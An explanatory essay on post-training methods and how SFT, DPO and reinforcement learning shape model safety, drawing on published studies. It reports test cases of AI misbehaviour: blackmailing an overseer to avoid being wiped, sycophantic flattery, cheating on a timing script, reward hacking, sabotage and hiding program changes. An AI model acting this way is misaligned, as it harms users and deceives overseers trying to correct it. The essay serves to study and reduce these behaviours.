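In *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) described RLHF as a series of approximations, any of which can take the result further from what developers want. The reward model approximates people's judgments, and those judgments approximate what is actually good. Training typically leads to over-optimisation, in which the true quality of the answers rises and then falls while the reward model's scores keep rising, as happened in OpenAI's early experiment with summaries.

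Gao, Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgments are expensive, a large "gold" reward model played the part of the human judges. It labelled comparisons, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and policies then trained against the smaller models. If $d$ is the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves:

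$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-*n* score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. Larger reward models and more comparisons allowed more improvement before the fall.

Over-optimisation can't be unique to reinforcement learning, because it also happens with best-of-*n*, which doesn't train the policy. DPO has the same problem, even without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models on the Reddit comparisons with DPO and two related losses. As the models moved away from the starting model, GPT-4's preference for their summaries rose and then fell, often within the first pass through the data. All these methods rely on a finite set of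 comparisons to rank answers unlike any in the set.

Over-optimisation comes from training a model too hard on an imperfect measure. SFT on fixed demonstrations avoids this failure because it has no score to exploit, though it can overfit its examples. Reinforcement learning makes over-optimisation easier because developers can continue training for as long as they like. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with either no KL penalty or a very large one. The best coefficient was about 0.01 to 0.02.

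### Sycophancy

Preference data can reward sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, by mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants often changed correct answers when a user challenged them, and praised a text more if the user claimed to like it.

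The researchers then looked for the cause in Anthropic's published comparisons. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people had preferred, even after controlling for other qualities such as truthfulness. People and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic response over a correct one. Optimising against the preference model behind Claude 2 made some forms of sycophancy more common.

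The data therefore accounts for much of the sycophancy, and DPO on the same comparisons would be expected to produce it too. But Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or SFT must have contributed. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, found that supervised instruction training made Google's PaLM models more sycophantic. They reduced the problem with more supervised training, on examples in which the truth of a claim was unrelated to the user's opinion of it.

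The best-known case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed it flattering them and endorsing bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

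The damage here happened through reinforcement learning, but the new reward determined what form it took. According to OpenAI, the older reward, also used in reinforcement learning, had been limiting sycophancy. The company's checks failed as well. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because its other evaluations and a trial with users looked good.

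### Loss of variety

Assistants also tend to give much the same answer each time someone asks the same question. In 2022 many researchers called this mode collapse and blamed RLHF, largely because of one researcher's observations of text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had in fact trained with SFT. The model gave nearly identical answers to open questions, even with settings that should have made them vary, and the researcher's write-up had "due to RLHF" in its title. The researcher discussed the supposed effects of RLHF with dozens of people over several months, none of whom pointed out the mistake, before correcting the title.

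The correction didn't rule out RLHF as a cause, because SFT could have copied the narrowness of RLHF models if they wrote some of the training examples. The researcher still thought that RLHF could cause collapse, citing an OpenAI model that had trained too long on a reward for positive sentiment and kept steering its stories towards wedding parties.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT and PPO models trained from the same base to summarise Reddit posts. They sampled many summaries of each post. The PPO model's summaries of a given post were much more alike than the SFT model's, in both wording and meaning. A stronger KL penalty didn't restore the variety.

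The formula for the best RLHF policy helps explain why. When two responses differ in reward by $\Delta r$, it multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. Suppose the difference is 0.1, so judges would prefer the better response only 52.5 percent of the time. With InstructGPT's coefficient of $\beta = 0.02$, the formula multiplies the ratio in favor of the better response by $e^{5}\approx 148$. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but it pushes a slight preference among judges toward near certainty in the model. DPO has the same optimum for the same $\beta$, so replacing PPO with DPO doesn't remove the pressure.

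SFT can also narrow a model, making it more certain of its choices without any reinforcement learning, as happened with text-davinci-002. Ouyang and colleagues measured how evenly their models divided probability between paired sentences, one expressing a stereotype and the other a modified version of it. An even split scores 1 and complete certainty scores 0. GPT-3 scored 0.41, the PPO model 0.33 and the SFT model 0.24. The test covers only stereotypes, and the SFT model's 16 passes through its data may explain its result.

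## Which training stage gives recent models their safety behaviour?

Honesty, sycophancy and variety all depend on more than one stage of training. For safety, some developers and researchers have shown more directly what each stage contributes by testing the same model at different points in training. Most of these studies, published in 2025 and 2026, found that models acquire much of their safety behaviour before reinforcement learning begins.

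### Gemini without its reinforcement learning

In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, a short post from 2026, the company's interpretability team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining. They ran SFT on these with Gemini's usual mixture of examples and then stopped. They compared the results with the production versions, which had also been through reinforcement learning. Among other things, the team measured:

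- how often each model made the wrong choice in short ethical dilemmas, and how often it seemed to realise that it was in a test
- how often it helped with harmful requests, and how often it refused harmless ones that only looked harmful
- how often it cheated when told to speed up a program, with a timing script it wasn't allowed to edit
- how often various behaviours appeared in its responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from users.

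The SFT-only and production versions scored very similarly throughout. The team hadn't expected this, and concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT combined. They warned against applying the result to other model families, and said it might not hold for future versions of Gemini.

The match is weaker evidence on the user prompts than on the other tests, because another model graded them and the team thought many of the behaviours it flagged were false alarms. If a grader makes the same mistakes about two models, the models will look more alike than they are.

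The comparison also can't show what reinforcement learning could have done. One reader suggested that Google might be bad at using it for safety, in which case removing it would make little difference. Another asked how much of the behaviour was already there after pretraining, since the post compared only models that had been through SFT.

An open model helps with the second question. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested Olmo 3 7B, whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. It has two branches, Instruct for ordinary conversation and Think for problems that need long reasoning. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which each copy's final answer gave real help, according to a Claude model, on two sets of requests:

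| Version of Olmo 3 7B | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT accounted for nearly all of the safety improvement in both Olmo branches. DPO then made the models less safe. Reinforcement learning reversed some of this on SORRY-Bench, but the final Instruct model still helped with about twice as many AILuminate requests as it had after SFT.

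Olmo's developers also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT. On SORRY-Bench, the version trained to follow precise instructions gave harmful help 10.3 percent of the time and the version trained on maths 35.1 percent. The version trained on general tasks did so 55.7 percent of the time, more often than the base model. All three were less safe than the Instruct model after SFT alone. But they weren't trained to refuse harmful requests, so these results don't show how well reinforcement learning could teach refusal by itself.

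### Who wrote the supervised examples?

Deleting the SFT examples that show a bad habit often works badly as a fix, although it should work if SFT gives Gemini its safety behaviour. In June 2026, the same team at Google DeepMind published a follow-up on why. They studied three habits of SFT-only Gemini that some other models lack: blackmailing people in a contrived test, doubting that the year is 2026, and expressing distress when a user keeps saying it is wrong.

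The team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data, varying which model wrote the responses. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, the trained model picked up both the blackmail and the confusion about dates. It largely did not with Olmo's original responses, or with responses from two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The distress depended more on the prompts than on which model wrote the responses.

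Even small groups of examples affected the model's behaviour. In 540 of the 10,000 cases, Gemini or the Olmo teacher had responded by playing a role. Using Gemini's responses for only these prompts was enough to produce blackmail, and replacing only these responses with Olmo's was enough to prevent it. But when the team deleted the 540 prompts and kept Gemini's responses to the rest, the model still blackmailed people. They found the same pattern for date confusion with 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date. The model apparently learned enough of the teacher's character from the remaining examples to make up for the missing ones.

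Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found something similar with political and religious opinions. They trained teacher models to lean towards one group's answers in opinion surveys, then used these teachers to train smaller models on ordinary tasks. The smaller models picked up the teachers' leanings, although their training data contained no questions about opinions.

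As with assistants distilled from ChatGPT, a supervised model here may owe its behaviour to its teacher's reinforcement learning. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been through reinforcement learning when it wrote the responses for the follow-up experiment. So had QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, the reasoning models that wrote the Olmo responses. The team concluded that once a developer has given one model a behaviour, for example by reinforcement learning, it is easier to pass on to later models.

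Google DeepMind's posts don't identify the teachers behind Gemini's own SFT data, so nobody outside the company can trace the behaviour to its source. The close match between the two versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro suggests that this model's own reinforcement learning added little to its safety. But an earlier Gemini could have learned to refuse harmful requests through reinforcement learning and passed this on through the examples it wrote. Cheating on programming tasks may have been passed on in the same way. People usually blame it on reinforcement learning, but the version without reinforcement learning cheated about as often. That version might also have learned to cheat in pretraining.

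### Why later training may leave values alone

The Gemini result could reflect something general about the order of training or only the data Google used at each stage. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, varied the data and the algorithm separately. They defined a model's value on a topic $T$, such as immigration, by the stances it takes when asked about it:

$$v_\theta(T)_s=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{X}_T,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[p(s\mid x,y,T)\big]$$

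Here $\mathcal{X}_T$ is a set of 50 questions on the topic, $y$ is one of the model's answers, and $p(s\mid x,y,T)$ is the probability, according to GPT-4o, that the answer takes stance $s$ (support, neutral or oppose). The drift over a training stage is the value at the end minus the value at the start. If a model's answers on immigration go from 20 percent supportive to 35 percent, its drift towards support is 0.15.

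Bhatia and colleagues ran SFT on four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, using two popular datasets. Alpaca's examples mostly took a supportive stance on the topics, while those in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, were mostly neutral. The models moved towards the stances in their training data, although nobody had designed either dataset to teach opinions. On immigration, a 3-billion-parameter Llama trained on WildChat drifted by 0.38 towards neutrality, mostly in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca hardly became more neutral, and drifted by 0.15 towards support. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat's neutrality came from GPT-3.5, an RLHF model that tended to avoid taking sides, so here too SFT may have passed on something that a teacher model learned from human feedback.

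They then trained the models further with PPO, DPO and SimPO on two standard preference datasets, Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless dialogue and UltraFeedback, a collection of AI ratings. On UltraFeedback, the drift towards support was:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

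Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal. That is a fair description of DPO's effect on support, but less so of the other methods' effects on climate change, where they caused more drift than the 0.15 that Alpaca had caused on immigration. Still, preference training rarely overturned the stance that SFT had set.

The reason seems to be that the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed much the same values. They differed in length, tone and style, so a model could learn which one people liked without changing the values it expressed. To test this, the researchers took 9,453 prompts and had another model write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it for each. They then labelled the same side as preferred throughout. On this data, when the supportive answers were preferred, DPO moved the Llama model by 0.53 towards support on immigration and SimPO moved it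 by 0.15. DPO was less effective in the other direction, which was opposite to the model's leaning after SFT.

PPO barely moved the model in either direction, even with this data. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and found that the model drifted more when the penalty was weaker. So PPO can preserve what the model learned in SFT because developers set it up to do so.

Liu and colleagues found another reason why the first stage matters so much. They used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually give different answers. By varying the mix of answers in the SFT data, they made eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, ranging from one that never agreed with the Democrats to one that nearly always did. They then tried to bring each version back to the middle:

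- A second round of SFT worked for every version, with roughly equal numbers of answers from each side.
- DPO on balanced data left each version close to where it had started. Correcting an extreme version took a clear majority of answers from the other side.
- With GRPO, no mix of answers could bring some of the versions back to the middle.

GRPO learns from differences in reward between a model's answers, and there are none when the model always picks the same option, as happened with models rewarded for abstaining. Reinforcement learning can make a rare behaviour common, but the model has to produce it occasionally first. When SFT comes first, it determines which behaviours reinforcement learning can strengthen.

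This makes SFT more powerful, but Liu and colleagues found that SFT and DPO exaggerated any imbalance in the training data, while training paths that ended with GRPO exaggerated it least. Both studies measured opinions, and a model's view of immigration may be easier or harder to change than its willingness to help someone build a weapon.

### Teaching Claude not to blackmail

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of how a developer changed the safety behaviour of its own models. The work began with a test in which a model works as a company's email agent. The emails show that someone plans to wipe the model and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, blackmailed this person in up to 96 percent of runs of the test.

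*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes this misbehaviour to a gap in Claude's safety training, rather than to Anthropic's rewards accidentally encouraging it. Most of that training was RLHF on ordinary conversations, with no examples of a model acting on its own with tools. In an unfamiliar situation, Claude seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In one of the scenarios, it misbehaved more often when the prompt gave it a name other than Claude.

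The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, SFT on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios. They sampled about 10,000 responses from Claude, kept only those in which it did nothing wrong, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This had little effect. They did much better by adding instructions to the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI in the world, and removing them before training. The resulting responses behaved no better than the first set, but they explained the ethical reasons for what they did. These are the average rates of misaligned behaviour over three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime:

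| Further SFT for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens of data | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in test-like scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| More scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last dataset is very unlike the tests. In its conversations, a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. Claude uses no tools and faces no threat to itself, yet 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations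 much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

The quality of the responses mattered a great deal. In the last step of making the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training. The experiment is strong evidence that supervised training can teach safe behaviour that carries over to new situations, which critics of SFT doubted. Someone who tested SFT with mediocre examples could easily reach the opposite conclusion.

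Before training the model to hold conversations, Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change how it predicts an AI will behave. They trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then ran SFT on ordinary conversations. With a large set of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although none of the stories was about blackmail.

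### What reinforcement learning added to Claude

None of this shows that Anthropic could have left out reinforcement learning. To find out whether the gains would last, Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller Claude model, using tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. Three of the versions had already been trained on the constitution documents, and two of those also on high-quality SFT examples. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, the versions that were better aligned at the start remained better aligned.

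But alignment also improved during reinforcement learning, even in the version with no special preparation. The early training and the reinforcement learning complemented each other, and the best model had both. This differs from the Gemini result, where the production models were about as safe as the SFT-only ones. The two companies used different data, rewards and tests, so both results could be right.

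What Anthropic rewarded, and in which situations, also mattered here. A scaled-down version of its older training, which focused on conversations, reduced the misalignment rate only slightly and soon stopped helping. The researchers then added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to some of the conversations. The model's behaviour on the blackmail and sabotage tests improved faster, even though it never needed the tools and the users' harmful requests stayed the same. Better coverage had helped SFT in much the same way.

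Kutasov and colleagues mostly used SFT because it let them try many datasets quickly. They report that the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. The large differences in the table therefore come from the examples, not from SFT being a better algorithm. An ordinary reward would not have been good enough, though. When the researchers selected responses with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF, the result was worse than the 15 percent they got from filtering out bad behaviour. The preference model's scores were a poor guide to how to act in such situations, and PPO would have optimised for its mistakes.

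They also say that their methods are "not a replacement for good RL training". If a set of programming tasks rewards cheating, they don't expect documents about good character to stop a model from learning to cheat. Anthropic still trains its models with documents, supervised conversations and reinforcement learning. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, but a perfect score on one test is limited evidence of safety. In later research on Anthropic's alignment blog, agents in a wider range of simulated jobs failed in other ways, such as altering records and hiding a change to a program.

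Claude wrote the advice, rewrote it and judged whether it fitted the constitution. It could do this because it had already been through Anthropic's RLHF, so this method also depended on earlier reinforcement learning. But removing the added instructions before training is a version of Anthropic's 2021 context distillation, which needed only a base model as the teacher.

### Shaping a model before it becomes an assistant

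Two other studies from 2026 tested documents like Anthropic's more systematically. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) added a stage between pretraining and SFT that trains a model on documents about how it should behave and why.

They first showed what the stage does with a toy example. They trained two copies of a Llama base model on different documents, then on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. The first copy's documents explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the second's by a liking for American things. After both steps, the first copy favoured cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The same examples can therefore teach a model different preferences, depending on the documents it was trained on beforehand.

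Li and colleagues then used the method on scenarios in which an email agent discovers that the company may replace it. They compared it with SFT on conversations that included written-out reasoning about the rules, the supervised part of a method called deliberative alignment:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B: misaligned | Qwen3-32B: misaligned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before either method | 68% | 54% |
| SFT with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
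| Documents, then SFT | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor SFT came close to this alone. With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer SFT examples to reach the same level. But on Qwen3-32B, SFT with reasoning caught up with enough examples, and both approaches brought misalignment close to zero. The documents may therefore only reduce the number of examples needed, and it would take a harder test to show whether they do anything more.

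Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied an earlier stage. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the training text about AI, and tested them on thousands of short scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45 percent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the text lowered this to 31 percent. Adding stories and articles about well-behaved AIs, which made up about 1 percent of the text, lowered it to 9 percent.

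The researchers had generated those stories from the test scenarios, which makes the last figure less impressive. But the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent on another set of scenarios that had no matching stories. The effect also persisted after SFT and DPO. When the models were then prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34 percent of the time and the one with the added stories 9 percent.

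Tice and colleagues didn't try reinforcement learning, so OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) is an important check. OpenAI trained three copies of a model about the size of its o4-mini reasoning model: one on Tice and colleagues' stories of good AIs, one on their stories of bad AIs and one on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on maths, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

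The copies still differed in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but by less than in the original study. The differences mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations, and the copies did not differ significantly on average when they worked as agents. On some tests, the copy trained on text about bad AIs behaved better. Reinforcement learning improved the models' alignment on every conversational test except blackmail, even though none of it was about safety. In OpenAI's experiment, reinforcement learning therefore mattered more than the text the model had been trained on before it.

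OpenAI's result contradicts Anthropic's less than it seems to. Anthropic trained its model on documents explaining a particular set of principles, then used SFT and reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training to test the effect of the stories alone. Li and colleagues also found that documents did little without suitable SFT afterwards. Training on descriptions of good behaviour may help only if later training leads the model to use what it learned from them.

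### How much carries over to 2022?

These studies weaken one argument for RLHF, that models can't learn safe behaviour from examples and apply it to new situations. Claude learned to do this from 3 million tokens of advice, and SFT made Olmo refuse most harmful requests. In the 2022 experiments, DeepMind's Sparrow broke its rules less often after RLHF than its SFT baseline did, but the newer studies suggest the gap might have been smaller if the supervised examples had covered the same attacks as the reinforcement learning.

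However, nobody had such examples in 2022. The SFT mixture that Tice and colleagues took from Olmo 3 has 2.15 million conversations, about 150,000 of them on safety. Those safety conversations alone are more than ten times as numerous as all of InstructGPT's demonstrations, few of which could have taught it to refuse, since its labelers put helpfulness first. OpenAI could have paid people to write more refusals, but it had no aligned assistant to draft thousands of careful responses and revise each one against a constitution. For Claude, that revision made the difference between 19 percent and 1 percent.

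The base models have changed as well. GPT-3 finished pretraining before the web had much text by or about AI assistants, so it probably needed more training to act like a safe assistant than a base model whose pretraining data includes ChatGPT conversations. The results of removing reinforcement learning from Gemini in 2026 are therefore weak evidence of what would have happened to InstructGPT without it.

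Finally, the dangers have changed since 2022, when developers mainly worried about what an assistant might write, such as insults or instructions for a crime. The recent tests measure what a model does when it can send emails and run programs. Some of the behaviour they cover, such as cheating on programming tasks, can come from the reinforcement learning that developers now use to improve reasoning. Safety training today has to remain effective through a long stage of reinforcement learning for other purposes, which InstructGPT's did not because PPO was the last stage of its training.

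## What did developers use once they had alternatives?

From 2023, developers could choose between PPO, filtered SFT, DPO and distillation, and several published what they chose. Their choices are weaker evidence than controlled experiments, because a developer may pick a method for being cheap or easy to run, and few reports show how well the rejected methods would have done. But the developers were training much larger models than most of the experiments used, and they had strong reasons to get a good result.

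### Llama 2: rejection sampling first, PPO later

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta built an assistant to compete with ChatGPT. Meta stopped after collecting 27,540 demonstrations because the SFT model's answers were often as good as those written by human annotators. It shifted its effort to comparisons, collected more than 1.4 million, and used them to train separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

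Meta then trained five successive versions of the assistant. Until the fourth, it used only rejection sampling followed by SFT on the highest-scoring responses. After that, it also ran PPO on the resulting model. The reward models scored the assistant above ChatGPT in both helpfulness and safety by about the third version, before Meta introduced PPO, but those scores may favour a model trained to raise them. In a human evaluation of helpfulness, the finished 70-billion-parameter model won 36 percent of comparisons with ChatGPT and lost about 32 percent.

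The one visible drawback of rejection sampling was that the third version, which learned only from the second version's samples, got worse at writing rhymes. Meta fixed this by adding the best samples from all earlier versions. PPO took between 18 and 37 hours for the largest model (200 to 400 steps of about 330 seconds each), which was not especially slow by comparison.

Many of the researchers had started out preferring supervised data, and thought of reinforcement learning as unstable and obscure. They changed their minds for three reasons:

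- Annotators vary in how well they write, and SFT teaches a model to imitate their bad answers too. Annotators agree more when they compare answers, so a reward model quickly learns to give bad ones low scores.
- A model trained on demonstrations can't do better than the best annotators.
- People can recognise an answer that is better than anything they could write themselves.

All three are reasons to collect comparisons, and none requires a policy gradient. Meta also counted rejection sampling, which is supervised fine-tuning on selected samples, as one of its "two RL algorithms", so its praise for reinforcement learning includes that method.

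### Llama 3: no PPO

A year later, Meta dropped PPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training for models of up to 405 billion parameters. In each round, annotators compared answers from the latest models and sometimes edited the better one. Meta trained a reward model on these comparisons. The best available model then generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model selected one for SFT. Finally, Meta ran DPO, mostly on the newest comparisons.

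Meta had also tried PPO for Llama 3. It found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow such instructions in ways a program can check, the 405-billion-parameter model scored 88.6, compared with 85.6 for GPT-4o and 88.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta did have to modify DPO by adding an SFT term on the preferred answers, partly to stop them from becoming less probable, the failure that Razin and colleagues studied.

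Meta's decision to give up PPO for Llama 3 can be read as evidence that reinforcement learning was unnecessary. Meta already had a working PPO system from Llama 2, and habit and past investment should have favoured keeping it, so its decision is better evidence than that of a small group that had never got PPO to work. But Meta published no scores for the PPO version and didn't describe how carefully it had tuned it, and tuning can matter more than the choice of algorithm.

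Another reading is that Meta kept most of what made reinforcement learning useful. Of the five ingredients in the 2022 recipe, Llama 3's training omitted only the policy-gradient update. It still used demonstrations, comparisons, a reward model and samples from a recent version of the model, although it refreshed the samples between rounds instead of continuously. Meta noted that using recent comparisons kept the DPO data close to what the current model would write.

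Both the samples and the scores seem to have mattered. When Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on its own programming answers without an outside check, the model didn't improve and sometimes got worse. Meta then ran the programs, returned the errors to the model for correction, and kept only dialogues that passed every check. This made the model's own answers useful for SFT.

The second reading fits the controlled experiments better. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO roughly matched GRPO, while DPO on a fixed set of answers did much worse. Llama 3 shows that a developer could make one of the best assistants of 2024 without a policy gradient. To show that the reward model and the repeated sampling were also unnecessary, Meta would have had to get an equally good assistant by training the same base model once on a fixed set of comparisons.

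The two readings also differ over what counts as reinforcement learning. Meta called rejection sampling a reinforcement learning algorithm in 2023, but in 2024 it presented the same method as part of a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning for answers that a program can check

*Tülu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). Its recipe starts with SFT and DPO, then uses reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the same institute, follows the same order for its conversational and reasoning models. In these recipes, SFT and DPO largely turn the model into an assistant, and reinforcement learning then improves particular skills.

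The institute also stopped before reinforcement learning when it made a preliminary assistant for *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which tests a different network design. It trained this assistant with two stages of SFT followed by DPO. The model still depends indirectly on reinforcement learning, because it reuses Olmo 3's conversation data, and reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning wrote some of the examples in the Olmo 3 datasets.

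Large-scale reinforcement learning returned in January 2025 with a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) began by applying GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, directly to a base model without supervised fine-tuning. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote responses that were hard to read and mixed languages, and it was a poor general assistant.

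To make the finished model, R1, they started again from the base model and alternated SFT with reinforcement learning. They tested the model after each stage, which makes it possible to separate the effects of reinforcement learning for reasoning from those of reinforcement learning for assistant behaviour:

| Stage | AIME | IFEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R1-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
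| SFT on a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Then reinforcement learning for reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Then SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Then reinforcement learning with mixed rewards | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

A few thousand examples were enough to make a much better assistant than R1-Zero, as one would expect from LIMA. Reinforcement learning for reasoning then raised the maths score by 15 points but had little effect on the other three. The last stage hardly changed the maths score but raised AlpacaEval by about 25 points and Arena-Hard by about 17.

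The last stage is the best evidence in any of these recipes that reinforcement learning still improves assistants after extensive SFT. The stage lasted 1,700 steps, and only the final 400 used general requests and reward models for helpfulness and safety. Those 400 steps probably produced most of the gain, since the earlier reinforcement learning for reasoning had improved the same scores so little.

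However, the helpfulness reward model learned from 66,000 comparisons that another DeepSeek model had judged using a prompt in Arena-Hard's format. The training therefore rewarded something close to what the test measured. Guo and colleagues also didn't try DPO or rejection sampling with the same reward models at this point. Online DPO might have produced a similar gain, since it does about as well as GRPO on these two tests in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment.

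Guo and colleagues limited reinforcement learning with preference rewards to 400 steps because more training could lead the model to exploit the reward models. For reasoning, they used no learned reward models and could train for thousands of steps. For tasks without a reliable reward, they relied more on supervised data from human annotators and hoped that a more robust reward model would solve the problem in future.

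So the return of reinforcement learning in 2025 doesn't by itself show that OpenAI was right to use it in 2022. OpenAI used it to make GPT-3 answer requests well, and InstructGPT's reward came from a model of what labelers liked. R1 was trained to solve harder problems, with a reward that came mainly from checking answers. Reinforcement learning could be the best available method for solving harder problems even if other methods can replace it for teaching a model to answer requests well.

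R1-Zero also doesn't show what reinforcement learning could have done with a base model from 2022. DeepSeek found that some of the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so even R1-Zero, which was trained without SFT, had probably learned something from earlier assistants.

### Many teachers, one assistant

As developers added more kinds of reinforcement learning, these began to interfere with one another. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a solution that spread quickly in 2026. A developer trains a separate specialist model for each field, usually by SFT and then reinforcement learning, and merges the specialists into one student model by on-policy distillation. Separate teams can work on the specialists at the same time, which makes a large project easier to organise.

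They trace the method to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi used reinforcement learning to train specialist models for search, programming, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. Programs checked the answers where possible. For helpfulness and safety, an AI judge scored answers against written criteria.

The report also lists the best available teacher for each of 12 tests. On six of them, all in maths, programming or tool use, the best teacher was a specialist trained with reinforcement learning. On both Arena-Hard tests, which use open-ended requests, it was the student itself after SFT. Reinforcement learning therefore produced better teachers mainly for tasks with clear success criteria. The list includes no safety test, so it doesn't show what the safety specialist contributed. Xiaomi's specialised models had written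 the SFT examples, so some of the student's conversational skill may have come from them.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further by replacing the final stage of DeepSeek's previous recipe, a round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, entirely with distillation from more than ten specialist models. DeepSeek chose the version of on-policy distillation that needs no policy gradient, because the version that uses one was often unstable. But DeepSeek still used reinforcement learning earlier in the process, training every specialist with GRPO.

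DeepSeek also abandoned the kind of reward model that InstructGPT used, which gives each answer a single number. For tasks that a program can't check, the model being trained also judges the answers, reasoning about each one using written criteria. Reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek needed only a small number of human annotations, so the human comparisons used in RLHF are now a minor part of the process.

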